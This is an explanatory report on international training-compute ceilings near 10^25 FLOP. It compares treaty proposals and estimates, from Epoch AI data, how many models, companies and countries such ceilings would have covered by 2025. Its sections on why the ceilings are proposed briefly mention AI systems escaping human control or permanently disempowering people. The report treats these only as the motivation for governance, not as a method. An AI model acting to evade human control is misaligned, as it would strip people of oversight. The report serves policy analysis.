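# How many actors and training runs an international ceiling near 10^25 FLOP would cover

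## What is a ceiling near 10^25 FLOP, and why set it so low?

A training-compute ceiling forbids training a new artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements based on such a ceiling, mostly out of concern that larger models could escape human control or cause other catastrophes. The drafts set the ceiling anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations, a thousandfold range.

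Near the top of that range, the ceiling is effectively a frontier-only cap, set at or above the largest training runs so far and binding only a few leading developers. A ceiling near 10^25 would also cover smaller models that many more organisations can afford to build. The number of additional organisations matters a great deal because each would have to declare its work and admit inspectors, and its government would have to agree.

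### Counting operations

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much arithmetic a job takes, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip, or a building full of chips, can do it.

In a training run, computers feed a neural network large amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. The total FLOP used is the model's training compute. Developers usually start with one very large run, which produces a base model, and then adapt it through post-training, such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on chosen examples.

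For language models a rule of thumb gives the training compute, C, from two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the arithmetic per parameter per token. Running the network forwards takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

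6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. Meta published both inputs, so anyone can check the calculation. Many developers publish neither, so outsiders have to estimate compute from chips, running time or spending, with a much larger margin of error.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, has drafted one of the agreements. According to its companion note, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take the same chips twenty years, or a thousand chips about four months. The note puts the cost of a 10^24 run at around a million dollars. At the same cost per operation, a 10^25 run would cost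 about ten million dollars and a 10^27 run about a billion.

The rule of thumb counts the compute for only one training run. It leaves out post-training and the compute used to train any larger model whose outputs served as training data for a smaller one (distillation). Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would count both, but not trial runs that people looked at and discarded. The same small model could then fall under 10^25 FLOP by one method and over it by another, so an agreement has to specify the counting method as well as the number.

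The ceiling is set in training compute because a developer can calculate it before a run starts and outsiders can verify it by monitoring the chips. Training compute also tracks cost and, roughly, capability. MIRI would ideally limit capabilities directly, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) defends the measure on similar grounds and grants that it is not infallible.

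### Ceilings and notification thresholds

Existing laws use training compute to trigger duties. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency duties on developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. Developers who cross these notification thresholds must submit reports or run tests but may continue, whereas a ceiling would require them to stop.

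In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that they generally favour lower thresholds than legislators have chosen. Some of those thresholds only trigger oversight, but several are bans, which one would expect to sit higher than reporting rules because they restrict developers much more. Drafts with a ceiling often add a monitored band beneath it, where runs may go ahead if the developer declares them, obtains approval or accepts monitoring.

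### The proposed levels

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out a draft moratorium that starts at 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses the same figure. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would also track AI chips and restrict some kinds of AI research.

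The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to ban general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless someone can guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, if it has more than 10^12 parameters, or if its developer can expect it to perform better than GPT-4. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, as Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, allows only a joint international laboratory to carry out training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and prohibits even that laboratory from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

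The high caps come from Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and from *A Narrow Path*, a plan associated with the campaign group ControlAI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare published proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and put both bans at 10^27 FLOP, with licensing from 10^25. The licensing threshold matches ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which would require a training licence above 10^25. But Aguirre asks only that developers report and register their runs at that level, and ties licences to a system's capabilities instead.

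The same comparison lists a strict ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for the "Pause Button" paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), but that label is doubtful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for a system that blocks runs above a critical level, if necessary through hardware that halts when a run exhausts its allowance, but its section on thresholds doesn't adopt a level. The section reports that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as "an initial ceiling", then says that crossing such a figure triggers "higher scrutiny", as a notification threshold would. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the later listing may reflect the intended level, but it is weak evidence of a published proposal to ban runs at 10^25 FLOP.

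| Proposal | Forbids new runs above | Lesser requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | Regulation from 10^21 |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10^24 | Declaration, approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| PauseAI | 10^25, unless safety is guaranteed | Approval above a certain model size, for example 10^9 parameters |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues ("Pause Button") | No level of its own in the section on thresholds | Cites 10^25 as a trigger for scrutiny |
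| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10^25 | Joint laboratory only, from 10^23 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | Licence from 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Reporting and registration from 10^25 |

Proposals in this literature often set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but they seldom ban all training above it. PauseAI's proposal comes closest, though it makes an exception if someone can show that the model is safe.

### The weapons argument

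One argument for a low ceiling concerns weapons uplift, the help a model gives someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, beyond what that person could manage without it. MIRI reports that in 2025 AI companies began saying they could not rule out that their models give novices substantial uplift. Rough estimates put the training compute of those models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A cap only on frontier models would let anyone train more models of that size, including developers with weaker safeguards and developers who release the weights (the trained parameters). Aguirre notes that users can remove most of the safety measures once the weights are public. An agreement meant to prevent new models of this kind must stop training runs before they reach that range, which means a ceiling of about 10^25 FLOP or lower.

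Aguirre, who favours the high cap, concedes much of this. *Keep the Future Human* describes a compute limit as a blunt tool that is unlikely to prevent systems powerful enough to cause acute risks unless the limit is quite low. Aguirre would rely on liability and safety regulation to deal with those systems, and keep the 10^27 cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. The choice between the two ceilings depends partly on whether one trusts national regulators and courts to handle weapons risk below the cap.

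It also depends on how much weight one gives the companies' statements. Failing to rule out uplift is much weaker than finding it. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is different from helping a non-expert build a weapon. Righetti suggests a randomised controlled trial as the sort of evidence that would persuade policymakers. Miotti and Wasil hold that developers should have to supply affirmative evidence of safety, so on their view "cannot rule out" is enough reason to stop. Anyone who puts the burden of proof on the regulator instead will want the trial first.

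The compute range is the weakest part of the argument. The developers have not published training totals for these models, so 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If one of the models took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a ceiling of 10^25 would not have stopped it. A ceiling at the bottom of the range also leaves no safety margin, even though the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling.

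Compute is a loose guide to capability. Better data and algorithms often produce a stronger model from a smaller run, as MIRI acknowledges, and the effect of post-training is harder to predict than that of the initial run. Scher and colleagues give the examples of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24. Both were near the frontier in 2025, and both have open weights. A ceiling of 10^25 would let other developers train equally capable models, and no ceiling on new runs can remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

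A narrow model trained only on biological data could be relevant to weapons whatever its size, but PauseAI's rule doesn't cover narrow AI. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter scrutiny even if it could do nothing else. A rule based on subject matter seems better suited to these models than a lower FLOP ceiling.

These gaps matter less because weapons are only one of several reasons for a low ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues list weapons alongside disinformation, cyberattacks, economic disruption and loss of human control. PauseAI uses 10^25 to identify models beyond GPT-4, without tying the threshold to a particular danger. Scher and colleagues count novel biological weapons among the catastrophes that humanity would probably survive, and are mainly concerned with AI systems that might permanently disempower people. They add that governments could support a halt because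 of the other risks alone.

### MIRI's reasons for going lower still

MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP would exclude new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but MIRI's reasoning starts from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. MIRI cites uplift only as one sign that existing models may be close to dangerous capabilities, along with anecdotal evidence that AI has begun to speed up research inside AI companies. It sets the ceiling well below the frontier models of the time, even though it does not think those models pose the kind of danger that concerns it.

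The main reason to set the ceiling so low is that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Researchers can use "scaling laws", which are based on small experiments, to predict how far a larger run will reduce a model's prediction error, but they can't tell from that error which real-world tasks the model can perform. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

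MIRI calls even a limit of 10^24 operations a gamble. The gamble is that 10^24 operations are too few for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. Runs below 10^22, the floor of the monitored band, need no approval, so MIRI is also betting that any illicit research after the start date will not make that amount sufficient. MIRI expects one or two years to pass before an agreement takes effect, and it set the limit low partly to allow for progress in the meantime.

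MIRI's note also distinguishes two aims that would lead to different ceilings. Someone worried about job losses might want a ceiling so low that no new model ever surpasses existing ones. MIRI wants only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, and it hopes the danger point lies above the best current models. Because it cannot say how far above, it recommends staying below those models as a precaution.

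A low ceiling would prevent people from training models that MIRI admits could be hugely valuable. The draft reduces this loss by letting people keep using models that predate the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP, and post-train them within a separate limit. The parties can also create exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and can move the thresholds later. The floor of 10^22 FLOP is meant to be high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident.

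Ease of monitoring, however, favours a higher ceiling. According to MIRI, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. At the same ratio of compute to chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use roughly 10,000 chips. MIRI chose not to give ease of monitoring much weight.

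## How many models had passed 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025?

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, counted 33 models publicly disclosed by the middle of 2025 that probably took 10^25 FLOP or more to train. It found another 22 that it believes fell short of 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out. There seems to be no published 2025 total for models trained with 10^24 FLOP or more. The available figures suggest roughly a hundred, but the true number could be much higher or lower.

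These models already exist, so a ceiling on new runs would not affect them. Their number measures how many runs the ceiling would have stopped if states had adopted it earlier. Epoch's count suits this purpose because it includes each base model only once, however many fine-tuned versions follow.

### How Epoch AI found the models

Epoch searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark tables and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. It went through every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware for a very large run (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance). It checked other organisations in its database more briefly.

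Epoch used test scores to find lesser-known developers whose models might have passed 10^25 FLOP. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to have passed that level (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese models, Epoch used two China-focused leaderboards and a lower threshold, including any model that beat those known to be just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

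This kind of search finds models that perform well. It could miss a mediocre model that an obscure developer trained inefficiently with 10^25 FLOP, even though that training run would break a ceiling.

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP. It judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because people preferred their output and both companies had the hardware. It found no image generators above that threshold, and no audio, biology or game-playing AI on that scale.

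One argument for a low ceiling is that it would reduce weapons uplift. In mid-2025, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have affected weapons uplift almost entirely through general-purpose language models. It would also have covered three video generators, whose connection to weapons is remote, but no publicly known model built specifically for biology.

### How it estimated their compute

Epoch calls nine of the 33 estimates high-precision. Most of these are calculated from the parameter count and dataset size, using the rule of thumb that gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. The same rule gives 1.8 × 10^25 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and 2.5 × 10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Inflection, an American start-up, announced a figure of exactly 10^25 for Inflection-2.

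When a developer keeps the parameters or the data secret, the hardware sometimes gives the answer:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieves. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a study that projects future model counts, the historical range is 20 to 60 per cent, and an H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days, roughly the length of the GPT-4 and Grok-3 runs. At 40 per cent utilisation the total is

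10^4 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

At 20 per cent utilisation the figure would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 60 per cent 5.1 × 10^25. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but not the utilisation can therefore only narrow the figure to a threefold range. MIRI's estimate of 730 days for sixteen H100s is based on the chips' full 16-bit speed, which is about half their 8-bit speed. At 16-bit precision and ordinary utilisation, the run would take two to five times as long. Epoch used hardware and running time to estimate GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

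Training compute can also be estimated from cost instead of hardware. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, Epoch divided the known cost of training by a cloud provider's rental price. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch had only the company's hint that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From this it estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and listed the model at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

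For several important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch had to infer compute from performance. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute was known. It then used these curves to estimate the other models' compute from their scores, taking the median estimate across all available benchmarks for each model. To allow for improvements in training methods, Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

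It checked the method by hiding known values and trying to recover them. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The individual results are more worrying for anyone counting at 10^25 than the average is. The test included four models with a true compute between 10^24 and 10^25, and the method overestimated all four:

| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) |
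|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Benchmark estimates would have put Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on the list by mistake. Four models are a small sample, but they suggest that benchmark estimates just above the line tend to be too high. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is on the list because its benchmark scores give an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is too high by the average error, the true figure would be about 7 × 10^24, which is under the ceiling.

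Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure. Epoch didn't apply the benchmark method to OpenAI's o1 and o3 because these reasoning models use extra compute while answering, which raises their scores without a larger training run. It listed them because they probably build on something at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had the hardware. But if o1 is GPT-4o with more post-training, the rule of counting each base model once means the two should count as one.

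Inflection-2.5 is on the list because Epoch assumed that it took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperforms, and entered it at 10^25 FLOP. Its developer, however, reported using 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

Counting only the high-precision estimates gives nine models at or above 10^25 FLOP, while including all the borderline cases gives 55. Thirty-three is a reasonable central figure, though the estimates for more than half of the models on the list could change if their developers published the real numbers.

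### The count at 10^24

Most public trackers use a lower threshold. Epoch AI defines a "large-scale" model as one above 10^23 FLOP, and Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the same cutoff. It republishes Epoch's data, which ran to 13 May 2026 at the last update. A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so many organisations can afford one that could not afford a run of 10^25.

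*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecasting paper that starts from Epoch's records, counts the notable models released by the end of 2023 as 54 above 10^23 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25. Epoch calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered many citations or users, cost a great deal to train or mattered historically. Many models meet none of these criteria, so the counts are lower bounds, and they miss more models further below the frontier.

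The count of models above 10^23 FLOP gives an idea of how large the shortfall can be. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 such models. It considered 156 of them notable, and only 84 of those had a specific estimate of training compute. A year earlier, Epoch AI's first survey at this level had found 81 models. Some of the fourfold increase came from new releases, and some probably came from a longer search.

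These figures allow a rough estimate of how many models had passed 10^24 FLOP. In 2023, 19 of the 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP were above 10^24, or about 35 per cent. If the same proportion applied to the 324 models known in May 2025, about 114 of them would have passed 10^24. Counting only the 156 notable models gives about 55. The proportion may have risen since 2023 because runs have grown, but it may be lower among obscure models. The true figure could easily be half or double the estimate.

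At least 41 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2025. That count includes the 33 models above 10^25 and eight named models between 10^24 and 10^25. Four of the eight are in Epoch's accuracy test, including DeepSeek-V2, which is right at 10^24. Two more, Yi Lightning and Movie Gen, are just under 10^25. The last two, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, are MIRI's examples. Most of the 22 borderline models presumably passed 10^24 too, though some may already be among the eight.

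| Line (FLOP) | End of 2023, notable models only | Mid-2025, known models |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 54 | At least 324 |
| 10^24 | 19 | No published total; about 110 if the 2023 proportion held |
| 10^25 | 4 | 33, plus 22 not ruled out |
| 10^26 | None | Grok-3, and Claude Opus 4 on a speculative estimate |
| 10^27 | None | None |

By this count, the 10^24 FLOP ceilings proposed by MIRI and by Miotti and Wasil would have covered roughly three times as many known models as a ceiling at 10^25. They would also have covered more openly released models, though perhaps only a small share of them. In Epoch's 2024 survey, almost half of the large-scale models had downloadable weights, but most of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, below the proposed ceilings.

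A rough extrapolation puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025 in the low forties. Kumar and Manning cite Epoch's totals of 24 models at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025, and Epoch's count had reached 33 by the middle of the year. The extrapolation assumes that the count rose by about nine again in the second half of the year. Epoch sometimes identifies a model well after its release, so some of the nine models added in the first half may have been released before 2025.

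### What happens when the line moves

Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, nine fall between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so doubling the ceiling would exempt all nine. The table below shows the effect of each further increase, excluding the eight models without a numerical estimate.

| Line (FLOP) | Models at or above it | Models that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Aramco Metabrain, Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra, GLM-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Nemotron-4 340B |
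| 2.5 × 10^25 | 13 | GPT-4, Mistral Large 2, GPT-4 Turbo |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | Doubao-pro, Grok-2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4-Plus, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o |
| 10^26 | 2 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 4 Behemoth, GPT-4.5 |
| 10^27 | 0 | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 |

The models cluster at the low end of the range because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs far less than one of 10^26, and because many developers were trying to match GPT-4. As a result, small details of a treaty's wording have a large effect on which runs it covers. Inflection-2 used 10^25 FLOP, to the precision its developer gave, so a treaty that forbids runs "above" 10^25 might allow it while one that forbids runs "at or above" would not. The wording matters in the same way for Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the limit in Bilge's treaty.

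PauseAI chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to pick out models more powerful than GPT-4, but Epoch estimates that GPT-4 itself used about twice that much compute. Taken literally, the rule would forbid training GPT-4 again, along with nine models that used less compute than GPT-4. A threshold at GPT-4's level would suit PauseAI's stated aim better and would cover about a third fewer of the models with compute estimates.

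The difference between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP is also smaller than the benchmark method's average error. Nobody can say with much confidence which side of the threshold a particular model in this cluster is on, even if the total is roughly right. Developers know their own figures, so a treaty that required them to report would remove most of the uncertainty. Until then, negotiators have to rely on an estimate of how many runs a ceiling would stop, and that estimate can shift by a third when the threshold changes by a factor of two.

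Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, clearly passed 10^26. Epoch lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but it labels the estimate speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 may also have passed 10^26. Its benchmark scores imply 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch groups it with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model when explaining the Opus 4 estimate. Some of the eight models without figures may have passed 10^26 too. On the published estimates, a frontier-only cap at that level would have covered two of the 33 models, and even if all eight had passed it, the cap would have covered only about ten or eleven.

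### The largest runs since mid-2025

xAI's Grok 4 overtook Grok-3 in the second half of 2025. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question opened that September, the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest of any model at the time, and asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027.

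Two more models from late 2025 probably took more than 10^26 FLOP. The online discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took 10 to 25 times as much compute as the original GPT-4. Given Epoch's figure for GPT-4, that would be 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The guess is based on the hardware the companies had available and is much weaker evidence than Epoch's list. If it is right, five models had passed 10^26 by the end of 2025, counting Claude Opus 4.

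The record for 2026 is poor. Epoch AI's summary, on a page that links to data from July 2026, still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary may be out of date, since the largest data centre it describes is less than half the size of the one on Epoch's November dashboard. According to that dashboard, *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the largest run would grow from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2025 to 10^27 by early 2026 and about 2.5 × 10^27 by September 2026. Grok 4 was probably ahead of the trend, so these dates could be too early. Still, someone has quite possibly crossed 10^27 already without publishing enough for outsiders to confirm it.

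The largest runs don't always produce the most capable models. In a September 2025 analysis cited by *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Epoch concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that rival companies had found through experiments.

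If GPT-4.5 did take 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, then GPT-5 took less, so a frontier-only cap of 10^26 would have let OpenAI train GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025. A cap of 10^25 would probably have prevented that, since GPT-5 could have used much less compute than GPT-4.5 and still exceeded 10^25. The choice of cap matters for weapons uplift because the models that prompted that concern probably used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

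### What the counts leave out

Public lists include only the models that developers have disclosed. A company might train a model for its own use and never announce it, or announce it months after the run ended. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period generally do become known, which is plausible for companies that need customers and investors. That reasoning doesn't apply to governments. A military or intelligence agency that trained a model in secret would have strong reasons not to disclose it, so the published counts don't give an upper bound on the number of such projects.

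Secrecy about compute affects the count at 10^24 FLOP more than the count at 10^25. In 2023 Epoch recorded 70 notable base models but knew the training compute of only 44, and frontier developers have tended to publish fewer details in recent years. Epoch makes up for this at 10^25 FLOP by investigating candidate models one at a time, but nobody has made a comparable effort at 10^24. Any tally that filters the database by training compute omits models with no compute estimate, even those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP.

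Smaller models also go unrecorded because few people notice them. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new releases every week and aims to add major models within two weeks, but it adds others only when it occasionally reviews the literature. A model may take years to get enough citations to count as notable. Epoch warns that two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the total number of models could be at least four times the number of notable models with compute estimates. The largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is well within that range. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP is nearer the upper edge, where the undercount should be smaller.

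Many entries with an estimate could still be on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch labels an entry in its database "confident" if the figure should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. A "likely" entry of 5 × 10^24 FLOP might really be 5 × 10^23, which even MIRI's ceiling would permit, or 5 × 10^25, which every ceiling near 10^25 would forbid. Errors in the two directions only partly cancel out in a total, because there are more models below each threshold than above it, so random error moves more of them up across the threshold than down.

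Finally, these counts cover models, so they omit runs that developers abandoned or carried out only to test a training method. Transformer reports that the big companies put a lot of compute into such experiments before they commit to a long run. Most experiments are presumably far smaller than the final run, but as budgets grow, some could pass 10^25 FLOP. A treaty that forbids runs above that size would have to cover those too.

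## Which firms, universities and states trained them?

Twelve companies trained the 33 models that Epoch AI found above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. Seven have their headquarters in the United States, three in China, one in France and one in Saudi Arabia. None is a university or a government agency, although the Saudi state owns most of the oil company Aramco. On the record to the end of 2025, a ceiling near 10^25 FLOP would have covered about a dozen firms and four states.

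Epoch lists models, not developers, so the table below groups its entries by company.

| Developer | Headquarters | Models above 10^25 | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
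| Zhipu | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. Because of that concentration, uncertainty about individual models affects the count of developers less than the count of models. Eight models have no compute figure, but all eight belong to OpenAI or Google, which both have other models well above 10^25 FLOP. Excluding the eight would still leave twelve developers.

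The doubtful cases are at the bottom of the table. Saudi Arabia appears only because of Aramco's Metabrain model, whose low-precision compute estimate is just 10% above the ceiling. The estimate for Huawei's Pangu Ultra is the same but more precise.

Epoch's 22 borderline models could add a few developers, such as the Chinese company Kuaishou, which made the video generator Kling. Another borderline model, Seedance, comes from ByteDance, which is already in the table. The 33 models average 2.75 per developer. If all 22 borderline models were over the line and came from new developers at the same rate, they would add eight developers, for a total of twenty.

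The tally includes every developer that has ever trained a model above the threshold, and some may not do so again. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up now called Z.ai, released GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 in 2025. According to a later Epoch AI table, each took about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly an eighth of the estimate for the company's earlier GLM-4-Plus.

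The later table runs to December 2025 and adds one developer above 10^25 FLOP, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in September 2025, and Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is right, the total at the end of 2025 was thirteen developers, still in four countries.

### Who drops out at a higher ceiling

Doubling the ceiling to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would remove four of the original twelve developers: Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia. Saudi Arabia would drop out with Aramco, leaving eight developers in three countries. Alibaba would drop out too. At 2.5 × 10^25, Mistral would drop out, and so would France, while ByteDance, exactly at that ceiling, might or might not be covered. At 5 × 10^25, only five American companies would remain (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI).

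A frontier-only cap at 10^26 FLOP would have covered xAI and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic. Epoch AI's later table raises its figure for GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26, which also puts OpenAI over the cap. The same table lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, which is under the cap. Google would be the fourth developer covered if the guess about Gemini 3 Pro's training compute is right.

No Chinese model in either of Epoch's lists has an estimate above 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling at 10^26 would therefore have bound no Chinese companies by the end of 2025, only three or four American ones. A ceiling at 10^25 would have bound three or four times as many companies, including four in China. The inclusion of Chinese companies may matter more to a negotiator than the total number, because it determines whether both leading AI powers would have to stop some of their training runs.

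### Who joins at 10^24

Lowering the ceiling to 10^24 FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft, would cover at least eight developers beyond the original twelve. The table gives the largest estimate for each in Epoch AI's later data.

| Developer | Headquarters | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Amazon | United States | Nova Pro | 6.0 × 10^24 | Speculative |
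| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M1-80k | 4.3 × 10^24 | Likely |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | Confident |
| Databricks | United States | DBRX | 2.6 × 10^24 | Confident |
| 01.AI | China | Yi-Large | 1.8 × 10^24 | Speculative |

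That makes twenty developers in five countries. Nine are American and eight are Chinese. The other three are Mistral, Aramco and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government. Five of the eight developers that the lower ceiling would add are Chinese, so it would bring the Chinese total close to the American one.

Differences in spending explain part of this pattern. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes many Chinese companies and developers of open models as "compute-poor". In one year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies with less compute try to use it more efficiently, and some have built strong models with less than 10^25 FLOP.

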